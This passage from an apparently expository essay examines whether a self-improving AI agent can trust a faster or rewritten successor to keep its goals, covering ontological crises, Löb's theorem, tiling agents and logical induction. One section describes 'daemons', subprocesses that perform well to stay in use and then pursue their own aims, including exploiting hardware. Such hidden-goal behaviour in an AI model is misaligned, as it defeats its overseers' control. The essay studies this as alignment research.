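| Right end | Match the ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right end | Count from the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second cell | Middle is the old second cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second cell | Middle is the old third cell | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second cell | De Blanc's best result | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose this agent can either stay in the middle cell or take a gamble that gets it to the second cell with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it somewhere worthless. If the middle cell counts as the old second cell, staying is worth 1, so the agent should stay. If it counts as the old third cell, staying is worth 0, so the agent should gamble. The agent can't use its utility function to decide which translation preserves its goal, because the function covers only four-cell corridors.

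De Blanc suggests that, before turning the agent on, programmers could specify a utility function for one model and translate it to every model the agent might adopt. The agent would then start with a complete utility function. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. An agent considering a speedup also can't list models it hasn't yet thought of.

It may not have to list them for every concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable accounts for the whole connection between the two parts, so anyone who knew its value would learn nothing more about one part from the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whichever such variable he uses, if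 and only if she could also work hers out from either part alone.

This is because Bob's variable must contain all the information the two parts share. If each part alone reveals Alice's variable, then her variable is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob may use a complete description of either part as his variable. Both choices determine Alice's variable only if each part alone reveals it.

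Temperature roughly meets these conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, well-separated chunks are nearly independent. If the accelerated agent takes Bob's place, an agent that cares about temperature has some reason to expect that its new model of physics will still determine temperature, though it would have to find out how. The theorem doesn't help with the corridor, because the two models disagree about how many steps it takes to get from one end to the other.

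### A pill that makes Gandhi cleverer

In the philosopher Nick Land's version of the murder-pill story, the pill would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence and might lead him to revise his goals, even radically. He can't evaluate the revisions in advance, because only someone who has taken the pill can follow the reasoning behind them.

According to Land, Gandhi must either trust something more than intelligence to guide him to the right action, or take the pill. Land argues that refusing is self-defeating because Gandhi cannot think about whether to trust thinking without already relying on it, and because a superior mind would solve any problem better. Land adds that those who refuse will probably lose to those who accept.

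Gandhi has to use his present reasoning to refuse the pill, but that doesn't commit him to trusting every process that would make him cleverer. The agent in the running example can likewise, without contradiction, reason that it should refuse a speedup because of a 0.2 probability of changed goals. A superior mind might also be better at solving problems but not work on the ones Gandhi cares about. Competition gives him a reason to take the pill only if losing would be worse, by his present goals, than winning with different goals.

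Wei Dai objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to subvert his values. He could also work on metaethics first, to better understand what preserving his values would mean, or study which methods of thinking tend to reach correct philosophical conclusions.

Jessica Taylor, who had worked on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that in practice, thinking a lot about metaethics will change a person's values. Dai doubted that it must, because some people think about metaethics, decide that there are no moral facts, and conclude that they should keep the values they have. Dai considered these people overconfident, but took their example to show that nobody yet knew whether correct thinking would change a person's values.

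Dai's suggestion would still be useful if Taylor is right, because the agent could do the preliminary thinking in small amounts and check its goals after each one. If this lowered the probability of changed goals from 0.2 to 0.1, the speedup would be worth 7 instead of 4, and the agent could accept it. The agent would gain 1 unit from the preparation, since it would otherwise have abstained and got 6.

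### Between fixed goals and a single destination

In 2024 Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis, the thesis that thinking more tends to change an agent's goals but does not lead every agent to the same ones. She rejects the view that all goals converge as intelligence increases. She also rejects a strong version of the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's formulation of that thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The stronger version adds that giving an intelligent agent a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal.

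Taylor's main argument is that fully coherent beliefs and preferences require more computation than any limited agent has. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit for each swap to something it prefers. Starting with A, it will pay to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and end up with A again but three fewer units. An agent that thought about this for long enough would probably give up one of the three preferences. Its thinking would have changed what it wants, although coherence does not determine which preference it must give up.

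Taylor finds a similar pattern in logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them as they compute. For sentences that nobody can prove or disprove, the final probabilities can vary from one inductor to another. But each inductor's probabilities for these sentences also shift as it makes them consistent with its other probabilities. If some of the sentences were about utility, the inductor's judgements of what is valuable would shift too. She sees no clean way to separate what thinking changes from what it leaves unchanged.

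Behaviour does not show where that line falls either. Suppose one agent gives two possible worlds a credence of 1/2 each. Another gives the first world 2/3 and the second 1/3, but assigns every outcome in the first world half as much utility. The second agent's higher credence in the first world exactly offsets its lower utilities there, so the two agents always make the same choices. Taylor infers that if thinking changes beliefs, we should not expect it to leave values unchanged. She regards this as a weaker argument, and it applies mainly to outside observers. An agent whose program stores its utility function separately could check directly whether thinking had altered it.

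She also argues from ontological crises, because she doubts that any translation will carry old goals into a better model of the world without distorting them. She adds that reflection changes people's views. For example, people who think hard about personal identity more often conclude that it does not matter whether a person keeps the same atoms. She finds it hard to describe such shifts as new beliefs serving an unchanged utility function.

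Taylor concedes that she has no good reason to doubt that something close to an agent with a fixed utility function is possible in theory, though she is less sure that anyone could build one. Such an agent would already have done a lot of thinking, and a bit more would not significantly change what it does. The agent in the speedup offer has a fixed utility function by assumption, so her thesis does not show that its goals would drift. But it does raise the question of how an agent with so much left to work out came to have coherent goals.

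### Subprocesses with their own aims

An agent's utility function could remain intact but no longer determine what the agent does. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a long search could create parts whose aims conflict with the agent's. Suppose the accelerated agent searches a vast number of programs for one that answers questions well, judging them by their answers. One program may answer well because doing so keeps it in use, which serves some other aim. Once it has enough influence, it may pursue that aim directly. Some AI researchers call such a program a daemon.

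In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Taylor describes an agent that wants to design a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens might supply a rocket that works but also carries robots that serve the aliens' own ends.

In her formal version, a design works only if a scrambling function turns it into a string that begins with 100 zeros. The agent can easily check a given design, but would need about 10³⁰ attempts to find one by trial and error. At a billion attempts per second, it would make fewer than 10¹⁷ in two years of thinking. The simulated aliens know two working designs, one harmless and one treacherous, and offer the treacherous one. Suppose a working rocket is worth 10 units to the agent and the robots would do 4 units of harm. The agent should accept, because it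 would otherwise have no rocket. If it knew everything the aliens knew, it would ignore their offer and use the harmless design.

Taylor first concluded that an ideal agent should be safe, because it could learn every fact that its own subprocesses had computed. She soon qualified this in *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, arguing that even highly efficient agents will probably contain daemons and have to use resources to guard against them. If an agent hands subgoals to subagents, which hand smaller subgoals to others, a goal can become corrupted at each level. The resources needed for protection may also build up with each level. If each of ten levels added 10 per cent to the resources needed by everything below it, the total would be about 2.6 times as high.

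She compares daemons to cancer in whales. A cancer that takes over a whale can't gather food, and anything that could gather food in the whale's place would need its own protection against cancer, so needing protection doesn't put whales at a particular disadvantage. But an individual whale can still die of cancer, so the argument gives little reassurance to an individual agent deciding whether to accept a speedup.

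Taylor also warns that an agent that cares only about an idealised computation will defend itself only against attacks possible in that setting. A daemon could then exploit faults in the physical hardware, which is a particular worry if somebody else built the machine.

One reply to Taylor's post suggests that daemons may have daemons of their own, in which case all efficient agents would end up pursuing whatever mix of aims efficient daemons have. Another expresses doubt that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated daemons, since the human visual system never seems to try to take over.

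In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asks whether even the smallest possible circuit for a task could contain a daemon. One argument against this is that if a daemon reasons about whether to do its job well and always concludes "yes", a smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning and just do the job. Christiano did not have a proof, and an agent would rarely know that it had found the smallest circuit anyway.

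### Other forms a mind could take

In her 2024 post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon asked whether every mind tends towards a fixed utility function. “VNM” refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Salamon suspects there may be several simple ways to be a mind, each of which reinforces itself for a time. People and AI systems that model themselves on expected-utility maximisers may become more like them, while others may develop differently.

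Her tentative example is an economy, which gets better at achieving things without having a fixed utility function. Suppose two people have $100 each, and the first spends $60 preparing for a possible flood. If no flood comes, the first has $40 left and the second has $100, so the economy mostly produces what the second wants. If there had been no risk of a flood, they would have had equal influence. The economy's preferences when no flood comes therefore depend on whether a flood was possible, which violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

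Salamon knows of no mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from thieves and invaders. But she also knows of none that explains how an agent with a fixed utility function could avoid "mind cancers", in which new goals take over parts of its processor. She argues that the usual theorems rule out this danger by assumption, because they treat an agent as able to choose anything it likes without using resources or losing control of its own hardware.

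Steven Byrnes replied that the usual argument for keeping one's goals applies to many kinds of goals, including following norms or being a certain kind of person. However, one goal may displace another as an agent reflects. Salamon answered that thinking is worthwhile only because it turns up things the thinker did not expect. She doubted that even a powerful agent could anticipate its discoveries well enough to stop them from destabilising its goals.

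Another participant, Habryka, defended the standard view by arguing that an agent with incoherent preferences can be exploited, as in a Dutch book. Habryka does not think this view requires an agent to store or even know its utility function, and says that both people and AI systems are many steps of reflection away from coherent values. Byrnes objected that a series of choices that looks like a loss may be what an agent wants if it cares about how it acts as well as the final outcome.

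Another reply holds that the threat of exploitation is one of several pressures on how a mind develops, along with limited computing power and the benefits of being easy to cooperate with. If so, more thinking need not bring an agent steadily closer to a fixed utility function. The case for coherence is also compatible with many different sets of goals, so it cannot guarantee that a speedup will preserve the agent's current ones.

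### Finished and unfinished goals

Much of this dispute depends on whether an agent already has a complete utility function or is still forming one. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models both cases. The unbounded agent has assigned a utility to every fully detailed option. The bounded agent has assigned utilities only to broad options, and can refine its values by distinguishing versions of each.

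Suppose an arborist values getting half of a rare orange at 6. On reflection, she distinguishes two ways of dividing it. One gives her the seeds, which she could plant, and is worth 9 to her. The other gives her the rind and is worth 3. If the two were equally likely, her half would still be worth 6 on average, but now she can ask for the seeds and gain 3.

London and Mohseni prove that refining the best available option has positive expected value under two conditions. The agent must think it possible that versions of the option will differ in value, and its current valuation of the option must equal the average valuation it expects after refining. If each refinement uses resources, and successive gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least the value of the resources used. With gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and resources worth 1 used each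 time, it should stop after two refinements. If a speedup meant that refining used almost no resources, many more refinements would be justified.

The theorem measures these gains by the refined values, so it assumes those values are trustworthy. Suppose a year of thinking left the arborist valuing the rind at 9 and the seeds at 3. The average would still be 6, and she would ask for the rind and count herself 3 units better off, even though she would be 3 units worse off by the values she started with. London and Mohseni explicitly exclude such changes. Their theorem covers an agent working out more precisely what it already cares about.

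For an agent with a complete utility function, including a rule for translating that function into any model the agent might adopt, longer thinking should change only its beliefs and plans. Such an agent can consistently refuse Land's pill. Daemons are still a risk, because a complete utility function doesn't guarantee that every part of the agent will serve it.

An agent that is still forming its utility function can't ask that the function stay the same, because part of the function doesn't exist yet. Freezing its present preferences could leave it with contradictions, or with no way to value what it discovers. Land is right that this agent needs to think to know what it wants. But it can decide in advance which ways of completing its goals it would endorse, much as Dai recommends, so it doesn't have to accept every result.

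Suppose the agent in the running example thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its goals will be different when it comes back. If every difference counts as a loss worth −20, accepting is worth 10 − 30 × 0.3 = 1, and it should abstain. Now suppose that in five of every six such cases, the difference would only be a completion of its goals that it endorses in advance, and it would still get the 10 units for a correct answer. The probability of a real loss is then 0.05, so accepting is worth 8.5 and it should take the offer.

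## 2013 to 2024: trusting a successor by proof

A small risk of changed goals may be acceptable once, but an agent that repeatedly alters its own program runs that risk every time. Suppose it makes a million changes during a speedup, each with a one in a million chance of corrupting its goals. Its goals then have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. To keep *q* below the running example's threshold of 2/15, the risk from each change would have to be below about one in 7 million.

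A proof might justify that much confidence, which informal judgement rarely does. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, expect self-improving AI systems to use some form of formal logic when they need to be extremely confident about their future versions' programs. They and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied agents under the strictest standard of verification, which do only what they can prove serves their goals. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but treats proof as the best formal model then available of how an agent could reason about a more intelligent successor.

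### Approving a player without knowing its moves

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as it did. Yudkowsky explains that they still had good reason to run it, because they understood how it searched through possible continuations. From this they could conclude that it would look for winning moves and be good at finding them.

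The Vingean principle extends this to any smarter successor, which an agent has to assess without predicting its exact choices. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincing characters more intelligent than himself. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, a proof may refer to the successor's acts, observations and internal states only in general statements, such as "whatever the successor does, the goal will be achieved". Textbook expected utility theory instead evaluates a plan by going through the particular acts the agent would take in each situation.

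A reader of the Arbital entry asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations on paper. In principle they could, but they would be running the program themselves, very slowly.

### From the successor's proofs to its acts

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (MIRI, 2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves, with similar goals. They called these agents "tiling" because each one builds the next, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

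Suppose such an agent has a goal G and a proof system T, and performs an act only if T proves that the act will achieve G. Its successor will follow the same rule. Before building the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve G. The obvious proof has four steps:

1. The successor performs an act only if T proves that the act will achieve G. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's program.
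2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, any act the successor performs will achieve G.
4. Therefore, building the successor will achieve G.

The argument is convincing to anyone who already trusts T. But the agent has to carry it out inside T, so T would have to prove its own soundness at step 2. A sound system never proves that 0 = 1, so T would also prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

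Fallenstein and Soares give a version that fits the running example more closely. Their agent has a fallback, such as abstaining. A component it does not fully trust suggests other acts, each with a proof that the act is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and performs the act if the proof is valid. As long as T is sound, the agent never expects to do worse than its fallback, however bad the suggestions are. As before, to approve a successor of the same design, the agent must prove that the successor's valid proofs have true conclusions.

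The agent only needs to trust T about which acts are at least as good as the fallback, but Löb's theorem rules out even this limited trust as a solution. For any sentence φ, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ.

### How Löb's theorem works

The proof, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out in twelve lines, uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Gödel's methods supply a sentence ψ that T can prove equivalent to

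"if T proves ψ, then φ".

The proof also uses the fact that T can reason about its own proofs. If T proves something, it can check the proof and so prove that it has proved it. Now assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then it also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. T also proves that it proves ψ, by checking the proof.
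3. From these two results, T proves φ.
4. By the assumption, φ is therefore true.
5. So if T proves ψ, then φ. This is equivalent to ψ, which means that T has now proved ψ without supposing anything.
6. Since T has proved ψ, it can prove that it has. Together with the result of step 5, this gives φ.

The argument applies whether or not φ is true. In the running example, φ could be "answering 'yes' is at least as good as abstaining". If T proved that it could be trusted about φ, it would also prove φ. The same goes for "answering 'no' is at least as good as abstaining". But the wrong answer is worth 0 and abstaining is worth 6, so one of the two sentences is false. A sound T therefore cannot prove that it can be trusted about both, which the agent needs to do to approve a successor that might give either answer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

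### Trust that runs out

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system than its builder's. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later system be the previous one plus the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the assumption about T₆ that the argument needs. All these systems are consistent if a somewhat stronger version of set theory is.

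The lower systems are weaker, but the bigger problem is that they run out. An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times, ending at T₀. T₀ is strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics, but an agent that uses it can't approve another successor by this argument.

An agent might use up its levels quickly, because Fallenstein and Soares count staying the same as a rewrite. An agent that leaves its program alone still has an identical successor at the next moment, and it needs as much reason to trust that successor as it would to trust a rewritten one. Suppose an agent starts with T₁₀₀₀ and decides once per subjective day whether to carry on. A minute at a million times its ordinary speed gives it about 694 subjective days, so it ends the minute with T₃₀₆. A second speedup of the same length would bring it to T₀ less than halfway through.

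Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a method called parametric polymorphism, after a programming technique in which one piece of code handles many kinds of data. In outline, the agent reasons about an unspecified whole number κ, the number of levels of trust still available. It approves an act if it can prove the act good for every sufficiently large κ. When it approves a successor, it relies on the level just below κ, and the successor reasons about its own level in the same way. Neither program contains a specific level, so the two can be identical.

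The drawback is a weaker guarantee. The argument covers any finite line of successors, because κ could be larger than their number, but it does not show that an endless line would achieve the goal. In at least one precise version of the method, each successor is still mathematically weaker than its builder. In its summary of the 2013 paper, MIRI accepts that the paper's methods only partly resolve the underlying puzzles. MIRI calls the extension to expected utility "very crude" and leaves open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it is uncertain about its environment.

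### The button that nobody presses

If a descending sequence of systems eventually runs out, the agent could look for an endless sequence in which each system proves that the next is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found such a sequence in which every system is consistent. However, its systems are not sound, and no endless sequence of sound systems can have this property.

The procrastination paradox shows what goes wrong. An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can either press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. The agent reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

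Every proof that somebody will press the button relies on a later proof of the same thing, and no agent ever has to press it for the proofs to go through. This happens even though each agent's trust in the next one seems reasonable and no agent is mistaken about what the next one will prove. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also affects a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

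They also point out that the Löbian obstacle helps here, because an agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that its next self can be trusted. It therefore cannot justify waiting, and presses the button by default. An agent that starts with T₇ could put off pressing it at most seven times. Any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

A deadline prevents endless procrastination, as a limited supply of trust does. If the button has to be pressed within a minute, the agent at the last step cannot leave it to a successor, and the earlier agents' proofs can build on what that agent will do. A speedup with a fixed end therefore avoids the problem, but an agent that could always ask for another speedup would risk procrastinating forever, much like Skyrms's agent that keeps accepting free information and never acts.

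### Endless trust about some questions

An endless sequence of sound systems is possible if each one trusts the next only about certain kinds of statement. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, starts from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and gives each system Tₙ one extra axiom:

If *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

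Logicians can give every possible proof a code number. For any particular *n*, arithmetic can check whether *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no number does, so each system can prove the next one consistent. Arithmetic cannot prove for every *n* at once that *n* encodes no such proof, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. The systems avoid Gödel's theorem because each one can check only its own case.

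The whole sequence is consistent as long as ZFC is. Suppose ZFC did contain a contradiction, and the first proof of one had code number 1,000. T₁₀₀₀ would then be plain arithmetic, since the condition in its extra axiom would be false. T₉₉₉ would be arithmetic plus the claim that arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all these systems would be consistent in such a case. It can therefore prove that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. But if T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that too, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC could do this only if it were inconsistent.

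Proving that a successor is consistent is enough to trust its proofs of statements of the form "X never happens", if a computer could check whether X has happened by any given time. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that X never happens, but X happens at step 500. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that X happens, by calculating the first 500 steps, so it would be inconsistent. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ can accept every such statement that Tₙ₊₁ proves. An agent whose goal is never to let something happen can therefore approve an endless line of successors. The systems do lose something at each step, because Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot. But from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength.

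Fallenstein and Soares show that some expected-utility goals can also take this form. Suppose the agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step *t*, multiplied by a discount γₜ, and the discounts have a finite sum. Let *u*(*a*, *t*) be the utility at step *t* if it performs act *a* now. The claim that *a* is at least as good as the fallback *f* compares two infinite sums, which no finite calculation can settle directly. The claim is equivalent, however, to a statement about all pairs of times *r* and *s*:

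Σₜ≤ᵣ γₜ*u*(*a*, *t*) + Σₜ>ᵣ γₜ ≥ Σₜ≤ₛ γₜ*u*(*f*, *t*).

The second term is the most that *a* could still add after time *r*. If *a* is worse than the fallback, the inequality fails for some particular *r* and *s*, and a finite calculation can find the failure, provided the quantities are rational and computable. Each system can therefore trust the next system's proof of the statement.

Other goals are out of reach, such as reaching a state in which, from some time on, a fault never occurs again. A system is 2-consistent, roughly, if it never proves a false statement of this form. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) shows that no computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent systems in which each proves the next 2-consistent. This limit does not affect a speedup with a known number of steps, since the agent can use a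 finite sequence of systems that trust each other more fully.

### Giving up self-knowledge

Ahrenbach approaches the obstacle through epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. The logician Raymond Smullyan had noticed in the 1980s that a reasoner who believes things is closely parallel to a system that proves them. If "T proves" becomes "the agent knows" in the proof of Löb's theorem, the argument still works under four conditions:

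- The agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge, such as "if I know this sentence, then φ".
- If it knows that A implies B and knows A, it knows B.
- If it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Philosophers call this positive introspection.
- It knows every theorem of the logic.

S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, meets all of these conditions except the one about self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach argues that any logic for human-like agents should allow such sentences. People understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". Game theorists also rely on common knowledge, which they define in terms of itself. Something is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge.

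S5 also has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent knows this axiom, so for every φ it knows "if I know φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, it then knows every φ, including the false ones. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has a similar problem. It assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this about itself, so by Löb's theorem it does believe a contradiction.

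Ahrenbach's two logics drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. What agents know is still true, and they still believe what they know and avoid contradictory beliefs. In the stronger logic, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open that it knows φ. In the weaker one, only its knowledge has to leave this open. Ahrenbach rejects the axiom that agents believe they know whatever they believe, because it would bring back positive introspection for belief. Löb's theorem does not follow in either logic, and Ahrenbach describes a case in which an agent believes "if I believe *p*, then *p*" without believing *p*.

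Self-reference can still produce a contradiction when Löb's theorem is blocked. Suppose the language contains a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew this sentence, the sentence would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know the sentence. That is what the sentence means, so the logic has proved it. But the agent knows everything the logic proves, so it also knows the sentence. This contradiction follows from just the axiom that knowledge is true and the rule that agents know all theorems. Ahrenbach keeps both, so the logics are not safe for an agent that can consider this sentence.

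Even without that problem, the logics would not show an agent how to approve a successor. They let an agent consider it possible that its beliefs amount to knowledge, but to conclude that the successor's acts will succeed, the agent needs to know that the successor's beliefs are true.

### What the slow agent can prove about its faster self

Suppose the accelerated self uses the same system T and only searches longer for proofs. The slow agent can prove, by reading its own program, that its faster self will act only on what T proves, provided the machine works as described. It can also prove that its faster self will find only theorems that the slow agent could eventually find too. But it cannot prove that all those theorems are true.

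The slow agent will also use T a minute from now, and it can't prove that its later self is trustworthy either, so this isn't a reason to prefer thinking at ordinary speed. An agent that insisted on proof would have to act at once with or without the speedup. In the running example, it would abstain and get 6.

The problem is hard to avoid even if the agent limits the length of the proofs it searches. The agent could go through every proof up to a fixed length and look for false conclusions of a kind it can check, but this would take at least as long as the search itself. Löb's theorem also has a version for proofs of limited length, which Critch (2016) gives in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* and uses for programs that cooperate when each can prove that the other will.

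The agent avoids the obstacle if it takes only proofs from its faster self and checks each one. It already accepts T's axioms, so it can accept each conclusion without needing the general claim that whatever T proves is true. The accelerated self then has the role of the untrusted component in Fallenstein and Soares's design. This works well for a single answer but not for a long series of changes to the agent's program. If the slow agent took a second to check each change, a million changes would take more than 11 days.

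If the accelerated self has to act on its own proofs, the slow agent needs an assumption that T cannot prove. It can assume that T is sound and leave its faster self with plain T, which is the first step of the sequence T₀, T₁, T₂. This is a modest assumption for an agent that already acts on each theorem of T as it proves it. Alternatively, the slow agent could use ZFC and restrict its faster self to a fixed finite list of ZFC's axioms. For any such list, ZFC can prove that the arithmetical statements it implies are true, but the faster self could not prove some things that the slow agent could.

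With Fallenstein's systems, the slow agent could trust its faster self in a limited way. It could accept a proof that a program never halts, but not a proof that a program halts at some unspecified time, because even a consistent system can prove that a program halts when it never does. To accept that a program halts, the agent would need to know when, and have time to run the program and check.

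If an agent instead assumes its own soundness, a result in *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) applies. A theory that asserts its own truth and identifies the exact program that generates its theorems is false, given a few mild further axioms. The paper also constructs true theories that narrowly avoid this combination. A slow agent that knows exactly which program its faster self will run, and knows that the program is its own, therefore cannot truthfully assume that everything it will ever prove is true. The fingerprint it uses to verify the machine gives it this knowledge. The agent can still assume that a system weaker than its own is sound.

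Like a Gödel machine, an agent that insists on proof may have to refuse a good offer, even if it trusts T completely. It can prove that its faster self will do at least as well as the fallback, but it usually can't prove that this self will find the answer in time. It can therefore prove only that an honest run is worth at least 6. Suppose there is a 0.01 probability that somebody will tamper with the run and change the agent's goals, an outcome worth −20. The agent can then prove only that accepting is worth at least 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × (−20) = 5.74. That is less than the fallback's 6, so it has to refuse. If it expects an honest run to find the answer, which is worth 10, accepting is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7.

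The same standard rules out acting on ordinary confidence in T. Suppose there is no risk of tampering, and the agent's credence that T is sound about everything relevant is 0.98. If the agent treats unsoundness as equal in badness to a change of goals, accepting has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4. An agent that requires a proof still gets 6, which is 3.4 units less. To act on the 0.98, however, an agent needs some reason to think its credences about its own reasoning are reliable.

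## 2013 to 2016: trusting later beliefs without proof

An agent can be 98 per cent confident in its own reasoning without being able to prove it sound. Mathematicians, for example, expect their later views on a problem to be better than their present ones, though they can't prove it. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at MIRI looked for a way to assign probabilities that would let an ideal reasoner trust its later beliefs in the same way.

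### Probabilities that refer to themselves

The first result came from a week-long workshop. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano arrived with the idea that a system should assign probabilities to statements it can neither prove nor disprove, including those about its own probabilities. He, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent the week showing that one version after another failed. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that seemed to work.

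They were looking for a way round Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate, an expression that applies to all its true sentences and no others. If it could, it would also contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if it were false and false if it were true. Logicians usually respond by discussing truth in a separate, richer language, or by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. In an excerpt printed in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano and his co-authors object that the second approach leaves many ordinary self-referring statements undefined. They use a single language with a symbol P for the system's own probabilities.

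The system can't know its probabilities exactly, although that would be a natural requirement. Yudkowsky shows why with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system knew its probabilities exactly, it should be certain that the sentence is true if it gave it a probability below 0.3, and certain that it is false if it gave it 0.3 or more, so no probability would be stable.

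The 2013 rule requires slightly less. For any sentence φ and any fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

The system is certain that its probability for a sentence lies in any range that has the actual value strictly inside it, however narrow the range, but it need not be certain of the exact value. It can now give Yudkowsky's sentence a probability of 0.3. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it assigns a 30 per cent chance to the value being a tiny bit below 0.3, which would make the sentence true.

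Nobody could run this system. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but gives no way to calculate it. No program could calculate it, because the assignment has to agree from the start with every logical consequence of the axioms. Such a program could go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, accepting each sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given those already accepted. The accepted sentences would never contradict each other and would together answer every question in arithmetic, and Gödel's work shows that no program can produce such a set.

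The system's trust in itself is also limited. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a system obeying the 2013 rule must assign probability 0 to the statement that it is coherent and obeys a rule of this kind.

A comment on Yudkowsky's post describes a further problem for an agent that uses such probabilities to make choices. The agent can take 5 units or a gamble that pays 10 unless a certain sentence is true. The sentence is true if and only if the agent gives it a probability below 0.1. The agent gives it 0.1, so the gamble should be worth 9. But if the agent is practically certain that it will take the 5 units, the rule hardly restricts what it believes would happen if it gambled. It can consistently believe that the sentence would then probably be true, value the gamble at less than 5, and take the 5 units as it expected.

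### Beliefs as prices in a market

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a reasoner that a computer could in principle run. It does not have to agree with all of logic at once, as long as it improves enough over time that nobody with limited computing power can keep making money from its mistakes.

The reasoner works in rounds called days, which can take any amount of real time. On day *n* it gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which is its probability for φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A separate deductive process adds theorems to a list. By day *n*, for instance, the list might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters.

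Traders are programs that buy and sell shares in response to the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. A trader's holdings have a range of possible values because many shares may be in sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved. There is one value for each way of assigning truth and falsehood that fits the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

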